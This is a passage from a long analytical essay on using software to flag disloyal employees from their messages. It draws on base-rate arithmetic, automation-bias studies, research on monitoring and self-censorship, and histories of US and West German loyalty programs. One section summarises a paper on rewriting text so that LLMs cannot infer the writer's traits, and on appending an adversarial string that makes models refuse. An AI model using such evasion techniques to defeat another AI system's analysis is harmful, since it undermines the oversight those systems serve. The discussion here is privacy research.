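| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Spies among those who pass | 2 of 8,394 | 8 of 9,959 |

The council's figures fit the formula. In the first column, s is 0.8, p is 0.001 and f is 1,598/9,990, or 0.16, so the positive predictive value is 0.5%. *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, a separate National Academies appendix, gives 208 innocent people for each spy caught at the same accuracy and sensitivity, or 1,664 innocent failures instead of 1,598. The difference is too small to matter, and the council warned against taking the numbers literally.

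The stricter test in the second column classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 0.10% to 0.08%. The National Research Council nevertheless found a widespread belief among federal security officials that anyone who passed was "cleared."

Changing who is tested reduces false accusations more than improving the test does. If one person in 1,000 is a spy and the threshold is set to catch 80% of spies, raising the accuracy index from 0.60 to 0.90 cuts the number of innocent people flagged per spy caught from 741 to 208. Raising the base rate to one in two cuts it from 208 to about 0.2. In another of the council's examples, 81% of those who fail the test are guilty when half the people tested are, but only 0.4% are guilty when the same test screens a workforce with one offender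 in 1,000. This is a strong argument for conduct-based investigation, which starts with a specific suspected act and the small group of people who might have done it.

The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. The Energy Department later narrowed its program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false accusations, but each innocent person tested still runs the same risk.

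### What human review costs

Employers have no definitive test of loyalty to follow up a flag. A reviewer may find out that a flagged sentence was a quotation, but can't establish the writer's attitude for certain. This weakens the defence that a flag accuses nobody and only starts a review. The council recommended a similar review process for the polygraph if agencies used it at all, with a failed test leading to further investigation and never directly to a personnel decision. But it also pointed out that doctors can follow a weak screening test with a more accurate one, and that no such follow-up existed for the polygraph.

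Suppose reviewers examine the 20,600 flags from the first example, and confirm 90% of the true ones and reject 90% of the false ones (both rates are invented). They confirm 720 targets and 1,980 other people, so 27% of those confirmed are targets. If they reject only half of the false flags, they confirm 9,900 innocent people, and the figure drops to 7%.

The work also takes a lot of staff time. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* reports that investigating a security alert took 75 minutes on average, according to a survey of 250 security and IT professionals. At that rate, 20,600 flags would take nearly 26,000 hours, or about 14 people working for a year. Reading a chat message could be much quicker, but finding out what it meant may require talking to several people.

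Reviewers who get more alerts than they can handle skip some and rush others. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes another survey, in which the average organization had seven people to handle 4,330 security alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. Unless software did part of the work, each person investigated about 229 alerts a day, which allows about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. Companies that sell AI for handling alerts paid for both surveys, so they had an interest in making the burden look heavy. But *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reached a similar conclusion. It found that false-positive rates had fallen only about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by much more.

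An investigation can also damage the careers of the people under review, even if it never reaches a finding. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. A commission quoted by the National Research Council said the officers concerned were in "practical suspension," sometimes for years, with "a devastating effect on morale."

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

American schools already scan messages on a large scale for threats and signs of self-harm. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that the monitoring company Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 from homework. The remaining third is far better than 3.9%, probably because troubled teenagers are much more common than disloyal employees. Officials also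 said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

Having people in the process did not stop police from arresting a 13-year-old in Tennessee over an offensive joke in a school chat. Her mother said the context showed it was no threat. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, which left little time to consider the context.

The best field evidence on human review comes from Michigan, where a computer system accused people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later re-examined 62,784 cases in which the accused had not appealed, as its Talent Investment Agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

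Review probably helped, although the state had not assigned cases to investigators at random, so the cases they reviewed may have been stronger from the start. Investigators had still handled nearly 10,000 of the findings that the state later reversed. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Software that infers disloyalty from a critical message can likewise mistake a person's motive. Those affected won a $20 million settlement after nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

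Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some of which came with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

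Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates for interview. Without AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90% of the time. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to disagree with the AI. People with good evidence against its choice might have disagreed more often.

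Other experiments found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made an estimate and then saw an AI's. They abandoned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a mistaken one in 29. Time pressure made the errors larger but did not make the harmful changes more frequent.

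*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did their real jobs. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the result. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time in one study, while other studies found frequent overrides. The 70% figure is hard to interpret because a judge who follows a recommendation may have agreed with it anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

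On those criteria, reviewers of loyalty flags are badly placed. In both experiments with the low switching rates, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a reviewer starts from the flag. Reviewers also seldom find out which of their verdicts were wrong, so they can't learn when to distrust the software. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, gives more reason to hope that people and algorithms can make up for each other's weaknesses. But child protection workers have other sources of information, while a loyalty reviewer may have only the messages. For some reports, the law also requires child protection workers to have evidence besides the algorithm's score before they investigate.

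Knowing that the software is biased may not be enough either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They warned some participants that their AI took gender and nationality into account and could lead them to discriminate. Those participants followed its advice in 55% of cases, as often as others followed a fairer AI. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Reviewers of loyalty flags would work for the employer that ordered the search.

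## Why a political label does not measure loyalty

Even a perfect detector of hostility to the president wouldn't show an employer which flagged employees, if any, would refuse to do their jobs. People use "disloyal" to mean at least four things, and an employee can be disloyal in any one of these senses without the others.

### Four meanings of "disloyal"

| What a flag might mean | What would establish it | What messages can show |
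|---|---|---|
| The employee votes for the other party | The employee's own account, or party registration as a proxy in states that record it | Hints, which may mislead |
| The employee disagrees with a policy | A sincere statement about that policy | Often the disagreement itself |
| The employee dislikes a leader | Candid remarks, made when the employee had no reason to pretend | Dislike that the employee expresses, but not dislike kept private |
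| The employee refuses or sabotages lawful duties | A lawful instruction, proof that the employee received it, and a record of what the employee then did and why | Occasionally a written refusal or a plan |

The EPA chemist who called the solvent rule a mistake may still apply it as carefully as anyone. A search for hostile language would flag the chemist but not a colleague who admires the President and skips tedious tests that the rule requires.

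Messages are sometimes direct evidence of obstruction. If the chemist wrote, "I've told the lab to lose the samples," the agency would have good reason to act. An investigator would then check whether any samples were missing, and the chemist's opinion of the President would matter only as a possible motive.

Real disputes also mix these meanings. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, cite press coverage of EPA staff who opposed the first Trump administration's rollback of environmental rules. Some reportedly refused to comply or leaked confidential information to undermine directives, while others left the agency. Someone who resigns over a policy disagrees with it but does not obstruct it. In 2020, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention argued with the administration over what to tell the public about Covid. Michael Caputo,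 the health department's top spokesperson, accused the agency of "sedition," which normally means inciting rebellion.

A claim that someone is loyal also has to specify to whom or what. US federal employees swear an oath to support and defend the Constitution, and the oath doesn't mention the president. Loyalty to a government means carrying out the lawful policies of whoever won the election. Loyalty to an employer might mean keeping its secrets from competitors, which in most companies has nothing to do with politics. Loyalty to a person means supporting that person in or out of office.

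These loyalties can conflict. If a president orders an official to destroy records that the law requires the agency to keep, the official has to disobey either the president or the law. The search that Reuters' sources described at the EPA also concerned attitudes toward both Trump, who headed the government, and Musk, who was an unelected adviser. A joke about Musk's cars is very little evidence of how someone handles a pollution permit.

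### The case for screening

The best argument for screening is that it could help an elected president carry out the policies people voted for. Voters choose a president partly for a set of policies, but those policies depend on unelected officials who mostly keep their jobs when the president changes. An official who disagrees can work slowly or leave problems unmentioned, and managers may never find out because the official knows the work better than they do. A government that waits for proof of a specific act of obstruction could reach the end of its term before it gets any.

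Presidents already choose some officials for their politics. Political appointees held about 0.24% of the federal positions in Spenkuch and colleagues' data for 1997 to 2019. These appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. Among career civil servants, the share of Democrats hardly changed from one president to the next, so every president inherits many staff from the other party.

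Spenkuch and colleagues tested whether this mismatch affects the work. They matched federal personnel records to voter registrations, then looked at procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government and oversee the contracts. Their data cover 15,187 officers and 1,079,923 contracts for services and works from 2004 to 2019, excluding defense. For each contract, they calculated

cost overrun = (actual cost − initial cost) / initial cost

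The researchers compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with the same officer's contracts under a president of the other party. Comparing Democratic officers with Republican officers could mislead, since one group might handle harder contracts. A Democratic officer became matched with the president when Obama succeeded Bush and mismatched when Trump succeeded Obama. The reverse was true for a Republican officer. The researchers also controlled for the month each contract began, so that a bad year for everyone's contracts would not count as an effect of politics.

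The average overrun was 18.6% of the initial cost. Mismatch added about 1.1 percentage points, or about $1,100 on a $100,000 contract. This is roughly 6% of the average overrun, though Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021) put it at 8% in an earlier draft. On average, 23.5% of contracts ran over budget, and mismatch raised that likelihood by one percentage point for an officer's contracts.

The effect was larger, at 1.8 percentage points, for contracts of at least $25,000, where an officer's effort and judgment probably matter more. For smaller contracts it was close to zero. Among contracts planned to last at least 148 days, mismatch added a delay of about 1.7% of the planned duration. The effect on costs was about the same size around both changes of president, so it doesn't seem specific to one party or to Trump.

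Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that mismatched officers had heavier workloads or harder contracts, or that good performance improved their promotion prospects less. They suggest morale is the cause. In 5.6 million responses to a survey of federal staff, employees who were more likely to be Democrats reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission under Democratic presidents. This evidence is weaker because the survey didn't ask about party, so the researchers had to estimate each person's chance of being a Democrat from their sex, minority status and department.

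The main result is good evidence that political mismatch slightly worsens performance, at least in this occupation. It is not evidence of sabotage, because an officer may check a contractor's invoices less closely out of discouragement, without trying to obstruct anyone. The study measured party registration, not what people wrote at work, so it doesn't show that employees who send hostile messages perform worse.

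### From an average to a person

About 24 in 100 contracts run over budget when the officer is mismatched, and about 23 in 100 when the officer is matched. A manager who knew an officer's party for certain would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the next contract would run over budget.

A manager also could not detect the effect in one officer's record. The average officer in the study had 71 contracts. If an officer oversaw 35 under each of two presidents, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two overrun rates by about 10 percentage points either way, ten times the effect. A manager would need at least 14,000 contracts under each president to reliably distinguish a one-point effect from chance.

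A department that wants fewer overruns can find them in its existing records. An officer whose contracts keep going wrong deserves attention regardless of party. The department could also give every large contract a second reviewer, which would reduce the damage from low morale without anyone asking about its cause. Quiet obstruction can leave some trace in the work itself. Spenkuch and colleagues detected a very small effect of politics on the work without reading any messages. The argument for screening is stronger in jobs that have no such measure, but it is also harder to check whether screening works in those jobs.

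Replacing mismatched officers with the president's supporters would help only until the other party won the presidency, when the replacements would be mismatched. And if the cause is low morale, treating officers as suspects because of their party could easily make their work worse.

### Whether monitoring improves the work

An employer might hope that monitoring makes staff work harder or behave better, even if the labels are poor. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 separate samples of people under various kinds of electronic monitoring. It reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

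| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as wasting resources or working slowly on purpose | 0.09 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |

Siegel and colleagues predicted that monitoring would be associated with better performance, but found no relationship. The other correlations are small. A correlation of 0.09 means monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the variation in counterproductive behavior. Part of this correlation could also exist because employers are more likely to monitor staff who already break rules.

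Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) studied why monitoring might increase rule-breaking in *Stripped of agency*, and described the work for a general audience in *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*. They surveyed more than 100 employees, then ran an experiment with 200 others to separate cause from effect. They monitored half of this second group, and the monitored half were more likely to cheat. The researchers' explanation is that people who feel watched also feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt they were being treated fairly, but most employees would probably not feel that way about a search for their political opinions.

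Monitoring can also lead workers to hide their work from managers. In a field experiment in Chinese manufacturing, described in *Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein found that workers under observation did this through codes and other costly means. Even a modest increase in a group's privacy led to a lasting improvement in its production line's performance. Bernstein suggests that workers used their privacy partly to try out better methods. Offices differ from production lines, and none of these studies concerned political monitoring, but they give an employer little reason to expect that political monitoring would improve work.

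### How people write when they feel watched

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an online experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. The experiment randomly assigned participants to read a reminder that the government might be able to see what they did online, a statement that encryption protected their answers, or only standard instructions. They then answered three sensitive questions about whether it was justified to join protests for political change, to help Russia avoid sanctions, and to invade Ukraine. For comparison, they also answered a question about working more than 50 hours a week.

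The reminder raised the share of "prefer not to answer" responses to the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points but did not affect the share for the question about working hours. Most of the increase came from the question about protests, which 28.6% of people declined to answer even without a reminder. The promise of encryption made no measurable difference, so a reassuring email from an employer that has frightened its staff may not make them candid again.

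The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, but by only 0.9 points among everyone else. Without the reminder, the foreign-media group was more willing to answer. Karpa suggests that better-informed people have a clearer idea of which opinions are dangerous. But people who followed only domestic media may already have been so guarded that the reminder had little further effect.

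Silence of this kind can distort the apparent balance of opinion. Among participants who did not see the reminder, 25.1% called the invasion of Ukraine justified and 43.3% called it unjustified. Among those randomly assigned to see it, the figures were 26.0% and 39.2%. Apparent support for the invasion among those who gave an opinion therefore rose from 37% to 40%. The increase in refusals on this question was only marginally significant, so the shift may be partly noise.

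A democracy is a closer comparison for most employers. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users a news article on a sensitive topic 19 times over six weeks. Each time, a random draw decided whether the article and its notification dealt with data collection. For example, one version of an article covered an abortion ban in some US states, and the other covered women who deleted period-tracking apps because of such bans. After reading about data collection, people felt 0.17 points less comfortable, on a five-point scale, sharing an opinion on the topic online. They were also less willing to search for information about it or answer a personal question.

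These effects are small, and Festic and colleagues list other studies that found little or no effect. In one, teaching 500 Austrian students about online privacy did not significantly change their behavior. But according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell 20% immediately after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. This was not a randomized experiment, but Penney measured what people did and not just how they said they felt.

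EPA managers reportedly gave their staff a warning similar to Karpa's reminder, except that it came from the employees' own employer and named the opinions at issue. Its effect on what employees wrote was probably larger than 3.3 points, though nobody has measured it.

Some people who feel watched write things they don't believe instead of staying silent. Schneier on Security's *Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech* argues that fear produces "conforming and compliant speech" as well as self-censorship. A critic who starts praising the president in Teams would look more loyal than a supporter who writes only about work.

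### Who disappears from the data

People with more to hide have more reason to be careful about what they write, so the opponents an employer finds may not be a fair sample. They would be if everyone became equally cautious, though the employer would find fewer of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a large agency intend to obstruct lawful orders, while another 2,000 dislike the president but do their jobs. The software flags 80% of those who write frankly and nobody else. When staff learn about it, 90% of the obstructors and half of the other critics start writing more guardedly.

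| | Before staff know | After staff know |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructors flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Other critics flagged | 1,600 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are obstructors | 4.8% | 1.0% |

The software now flags only 8% of obstructors, down from 80%, although it has not changed. The people it still flags are mostly those who grumble openly because they have nothing to hide, or who haven't heard about the monitoring. This problem adds to the false accusations that arise when targets are rare. The total number of flags has also halved, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign that the workforce has become more loyal.

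No study has tested whether would-be saboteurs are the first to go quiet, because researchers can't identify them. The nearest evidence is the difference between Karpa's two groups, and a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong that Festic and colleagues summarize. After a national security law took effect there, opponents of the government were more afraid of it and guarded their privacy more closely. They also became more politically active, so a drop in visible dissent can coincide with a rise in opposition.

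*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that rewrites a text to hide the writer's personal traits from LLMs. One model identifies the words that contribute most to a guess about a trait, such as the writer's location. A second model guesses the trait and explains its reasoning step by step. An LLM then rewrites the passages that revealed the trait, and the process repeats.

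On a set of artificial comments, rewriting cut GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring traits of the writers from 71% to 27%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68% to 24%. An LLM judged that the rewritten texts mostly kept their meaning and remained readable. The tests covered eight traits, including age, income and place of birth, but not politics. With a small Llama model, accuracy on location fell from 74% to 7%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 79% to 53%, about what guessing would achieve. Party preference would probably behave like gender. Rewriting might therefore reduce a system that must answer "Republican" or "Democrat" to guessing, but the system would still label every writer.

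Yan and colleagues also tried ending a text with a short string that makes a model refuse to answer. Combined with rewriting, this brought accuracy below 5% on most of the open models they tested. Finding the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities. An employee wouldn't have that access to the employer's model, but strings found on one model often worked on others. The string would also probably look odd at the end of a Teams message.

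Rewriting is more practical because any chatbot can attempt a simple version. Someone planning to leak documents might make the effort for every message, but a chemist complaining about a solvent rule probably wouldn't. An employee who pasted a candid draft into the company's own AI assistant would also leave the original wording in the stored prompt.

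## How earlier loyalty screening went wrong

Governments in the United States (from 1947), West Germany (from 1972) and Turkey (from 2016) searched for disloyal employees without waiting for them to do anything wrong. They could not observe loyalty directly, so each relied on a proxy. American officials looked mainly at membership of suspect organizations, West German officials at membership of legal but radical parties, and Turkish officials at the use of a messaging app.

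### The Attorney General's list

In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on about two million civilian federal employees and all job applicants. *Executive Order 9835* (1947) called for "complete and unswerving loyalty" but described the loyalty of nearly all employees as beyond question. Three weeks before signing it, Truman had written to a state governor that "the country is perfectly safe so far as Communism is concerned" (Goldstein, 2006, *Prelude to McCarthyism*). Republicans had just won Congress after campaigning against Communists in government, and Truman probably wanted to act before they did.

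Attorney General Tom Clark told the commission that designed the program that the government employed only about two dozen Communists, but that even one disloyal person was a serious threat. If Clark's estimate was right, about one employee in 80,000 was a Communist. A check that wrongly flagged one innocent employee in 1,000 would have flagged about 2,000 innocent people to find at most 24 Communists.

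According to *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* (Handler, 2026), officials compared each name with the files of the FBI, the Civil Service Commission, military intelligence and local police. Anything "derogatory" led to a full investigation, and a loyalty board in the employee's agency considered the results. An accused employee could bring a lawyer to a hearing, then appeal to the head of the agency and finally to a central Loyalty Review Board.

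The order named six kinds of evidence, most of them conduct such as sabotage, spying, leaking secrets or advocating revolution. The broadest kind was membership in, or "sympathetic association" with, any organization that the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. The Justice Department published its list of about 90 such organizations in December 1947 without giving them notice or a hearing, and it released little about its criteria. State governments, defense contractors and hotels soon used the list to turn people away, although it was officially meant only to guide decisions about federal staff.

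Membership was a poor proxy because Communists had deliberately joined causes that many other people supported. From 1938, Communists worked alongside liberals on shared aims such as ending discrimination in employment, according to *The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961). In 1946 Arthur Flemming, the head of the Civil Service Commission, defended its policy of not asking applicants about groups that had backed the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War. He said that plenty of "very good progressives or liberals" had backed that side too.

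During the Second World War, Congressman Martin Dies, who chaired the House committee on "un-American" activities, gave the Attorney General the names of 1,121 supposedly disloyal employees. Agencies dismissed only two of them.

The Loyalty Review Board told agencies that membership in a listed organization was only one piece of evidence and that they had to consider what the employee had done there. But it also barred agency boards from reexamining whether a listed organization was subversive, so employees could dispute only their own part in it. Eleanor Bontecou, a lawyer who represented federal employees, thought that in some prominent cases past memberships created a presumption of disloyalty that was "almost impossible to overcome."

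### Unnamed informants

Much of the evidence came from people the accused could not question. The FBI could withhold its informants' names, so employees usually received only vague charges. Rackow notes that even the board members often did not know who had made the original complaint.

*Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ* (Harkness and Harkness, November 1955) defended this secrecy. Its best example was a St. Louis trial of five Communists, where four FBI informants inside the party testified and so ended their usefulness as spies. One of them had reported some 500 party members and 3,000 sympathizers. If the FBI had produced him at a loyalty hearing years earlier, the party would have expelled him and the prosecutors would have lost his evidence. Truman had argued in a March 1950 statement (Truman Library, 1950) that opening the files would also be unfair to innocent people who appeared in them.

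The argument is persuasive for an undercover agent inside the Communist Party but much weaker for neighbors, colleagues and other acquaintances, who also supplied information and faced no comparable danger. Anonymity encouraged them to talk, as Harkness and Harkness point out, but it also meant nobody could ask them in front of the accused whether they had a grudge or had misunderstood.

The Loyalty Review Board let agency boards ask the FBI how reliable an informant was, and told them to give less weight to witnesses who failed to appear. This helped a little, but the FBI was still vouching for its own sources. The courts were slow to intervene. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Dorothy Bailey, who had been unable to confront her accusers, and the Supreme Court split evenly on the case in 1951. Chief Justice Earl Warren did not condemn "faceless informers" until 1959 (Kutler,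 1986, *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450*).

Hearings could also test employees' attitudes. In a transcript published in Time's *An Orwellian Glimpse*, a board member asked an employee whether she would report her brother if he were planning sabotage. She said she certainly would. Nearly a year after her suspension, the agency dismissed her because her record was "not clearly consistent" with national security.

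### A lower standard of proof

The government changed the test for dismissal twice.

| Order signed | Grounds for dismissal |
|---|---|
| March 1947 | "Reasonable grounds" for believing that the employee is disloyal |
| April 1951 | A "reasonable doubt" about the employee's loyalty |
| April 1953 | Employment that is not "clearly consistent with the interests of national security" |

Even the first wording was ambiguous. At the Loyalty Review Board's first meeting, its chairman, Seth Richardson, took it to mean that employees had to prove their loyalty beyond a reasonable doubt. After a colleague objected, the board settled on a much fairer reading, which required the evidence of disloyalty to outweigh the evidence against it.

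The 1951 wording moved the burden of proof back towards the employee, because someone who is probably loyal can still be the subject of a reasonable doubt, especially if the doubt comes from an informant whom nobody can question. Truman made the change under pressure from Congress, where critics took the small number of dismissals as a sign that the boards were lax and gave little weight to the possibility that few employees were disloyal.

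Snow's *Report on Loyalty Security Performance* covers the period from 1947 to the end of 1952 at the State Department's loyalty board, which he chaired. The board made no finding of disloyalty under the original standard, but made three promptly after the standard changed. The change also required the board to reconsider people it had already cleared.

The State Department had cleared John S. Service, a diplomat who specialized in China, several times before the Loyalty Review Board took over his case. The board found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty and had him dismissed in 1951. The Supreme Court overturned the dismissal in 1957 because the department had broken its own rules. The Court did not decide whether the doubt had been reasonable.

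Snow had an interest in defending his board, but he gave specific figures on Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations. McCarthy had accused 61 people who worked at the department of being Communists or loyal to the Communist Party. Officials eventually rated four of them ineligible for employment, two on security grounds and two, including Service, on loyalty grounds.

### How many people lost their jobs

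Time's *Some Were Disloyal* gives Attorney General Clark's early count of 2,110,521 employees found loyal and 6,344 who had needed further investigation by the FBI. Of the latter, 883 had resigned rather than face a hearing, and 44 had been mistaken for suspects with the same name who did not work for the government. The boards had by then decided 1,092 cases and judged 59 employees disloyal, which is 5.4% of the cases decided and about one in 36,000 of everyone checked.

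The employees could appeal even these 59 verdicts. By Handler's figures, the Loyalty Review Board ruled on 415 people between 1948 and 1953 and found 181 of them, or 44%, eligible for employment. The agencies had cleared a few of these people before the board reopened their cases on its own initiative, but most had lost at an earlier stage.

Later totals range from about 300 dismissals to about 2,700, largely because they cover different periods and programs. *Loyalty Boards in U.S.* (the Press, New Zealand, 1951) gives the Loyalty Review Board's figure of 308 employees dismissed for disloyalty since 1947. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* quotes an estimate of 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations between 1947 and 1956, a period that includes the broader program with which President Eisenhower replaced Truman's in 1953.

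| Number | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 308 | 1947 to April 1951 | Dismissals for disloyalty | Press |
| 200 to 300 | 1948 to 1953 | Employees found disloyal | Handler |
| About 2,700 | 1947 to 1956 | Dismissals under both presidents | Truman Library |
| 2,727 | Late May to December 1953 | Dismissals and resignations under Eisenhower | Rackow |
| 6,926 | Late May 1953 to June 1954 | Dismissals and resignations under Eisenhower | Rackow |

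The first two rows describe the loyalty program in the strict sense, and about 300 is the right order of magnitude for it. The rows don't agree exactly, and Handler's yearly numbers of cases add up to 15,700, although the printed total is 13,086. The figure of 2,700 is better for the whole period, but it is not a count of proven cases of disloyalty. It is close to the 2,727 in the next row only by coincidence, since that row covers seven months and includes people who resigned.

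Resignations are even harder to count. Handler's table lists 2,162 people who resigned before a decision. Handler suggests that the estimate of 12,000 may include people who left before an investigation began or after it ended. Some of those who resigned may have been disloyal, and others may have been innocent but unable to face a hearing.

The Eisenhower figures are large because his order replaced "disloyal" with "security risk," a category that also covered heavy drinking, criminal conduct, mental illness and "sexual perversion," which in practice meant homosexuality. Of the 2,727 people in the 1953 count, 429 had "subversive information" in their files. Philip Young, head of the Civil Service Commission, could not tell Congress how many of the 429 had lost their jobs for disloyalty, or whether any were Communists. An Air Force security officer offered to bet that up to 95% of the "risk"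 dismissals credited to his service were ordinary cases of unsuitability. *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program* gives a later total of 8,008 people removed as security risks, 5,912 of them for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

Leading Republicans spoke as if "security risk" meant "subversive," so the program appeared to find far more disloyalty than it did. Agencies also reported conflicting figures. The State Department reported removing 590 security risks, 11 of them subversive, while the Civil Service Commission reported 117 for that department, 43 of them subversive.

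The wider category harmed people who were no threat. Harkness and Harkness, who approved of the policy, reported that the government had dismissed 788 gay employees or allowed them to resign under the Eisenhower program by 1955. The justification was that foreign agents could blackmail them, but the threat of dismissal was a large part of what made blackmail possible.

### Abraham Chasanow

Abraham Chasanow had worked at the Navy's Hydrographic Office for 23 years when the Navy suspended him without pay in July 1953. He lived in Greenbelt, Maryland, where he had led the citizens' association and served as a director of the Lions Club. Unidentified informants had described him as a leader of "a radical group" in the town. The charges also included associating with people "suspected of having Communistic tendencies" and attending a party that raised money for victims of the Spanish Civil War.

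A security board heard the case and cleared Chasanow unanimously. The Navy overruled the board and removed him from his job in April 1954. Chasanow told his story publicly, and the reporter Anthony Lewis wrote a series of articles about it. The Navy announced a new hearing in May. The new board found him an "above average loyal American citizen" whose contacts with suspected people had been brief and had taken place before anyone identified those people as subversive. In September, 13 months after the suspension, an assistant secretary of the Navy apologized for "a grave injustice" and said the informants had done a disservice to the nation's security procedures. Chasanow received his back pay.

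The first human review in this case reached the right result, but a superior overruled it. Publicity finally saved Chasanow, though few accused employees could count on it and many would have dreaded it. Lewis won a Pulitzer Prize for the articles. The American Jewish Congress praised the apology but asked the government to investigate whether antisemitism had played a part in the charges, which is hard to establish when the accusers are anonymous.

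### Whether the program caught spies

Truman's critics were right that Soviet spies in the US government were a real danger. In November 1945 Elizabeth Bentley told the FBI in detail about her work as a Soviet agent, as Time's *The White Case Record* recounts. Decoded Soviet cables, which the government kept secret for decades, later confirmed that the espionage had been extensive.

There is little evidence, however, that mass screening found the spies. Bentley confessed more than a year before Truman's order. The codebreakers started from intercepted Soviet messages and worked towards the people mentioned in them, which is close to a conduct-based investigation. The loyalty program failed to detect Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee who passed documents to a Soviet agent. The Loyalty Review Board cleared William Remington, a government economist whom others later accused of spying.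 By mid-1952, according to the historian Robert Ferrell, loyalty boards had dismissed or refused to employ 378 people, and none of the cases had uncovered espionage. According to Kutler, the Civil Service Commission acknowledged in 1954 that its investigations had found no Communist or fellow traveler.

The best example in defense of loyalty screening is Joseph Petersen, who worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking service. Petersen had passed his loyalty check under Truman. According to Harkness and Harkness, the NSA rechecked him after Eisenhower's election because of allegations about his private life, found that secret documents were missing, and called in the FBI. Petersen had taken some of the documents home, and he went to prison.

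Petersen's case was a success for rechecking people, but a weak one for testing their loyalty. According to Time's *To Avoid Embarrassment*, he was not a Communist and had been giving secrets to the Netherlands, an American ally. The NSA writes that its officials never agreed on a motive. An inventory of secret documents could have pointed to him, but a list of communist organizations would not have.

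The program may have had benefits that these cases don't capture, such as discouraging spies from applying for government jobs or prompting some who were already there to resign before a hearing. Snow mentions 51 State Department employees who left before the board reached a decision, at least 20 of whom were due to face formal charges. Nobody can say how many of them were guilty. This made the program hard to evaluate, because its supporters could always credit it with removing threats that left no evidence.

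### West Germany's Radicals Decree

West Germany held civil servants to a stricter standard of loyalty. The law required them to stand up for the "free democratic basic order" at all times, a rule shaped by the memory of officials who had helped destroy the Weimar Republic. In January 1972, Chancellor Willy Brandt and the leaders of the federal states agreed on how to apply this rule to radicals. Under their agreement, known as the Radicals Decree, membership of an organization with anti-constitutional aims cast doubt on an applicant's loyalty, and that doubt normally justified rejection.

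The rule resembled the American standard of 1951, with the important addition that the organization could be legal. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party in Germany, and it never banned the German Communist Party (DKP), whose members were among the decree's main targets. A person could therefore lose the chance to teach French because they had legally voted for the party, joined it and stood for office on its behalf.

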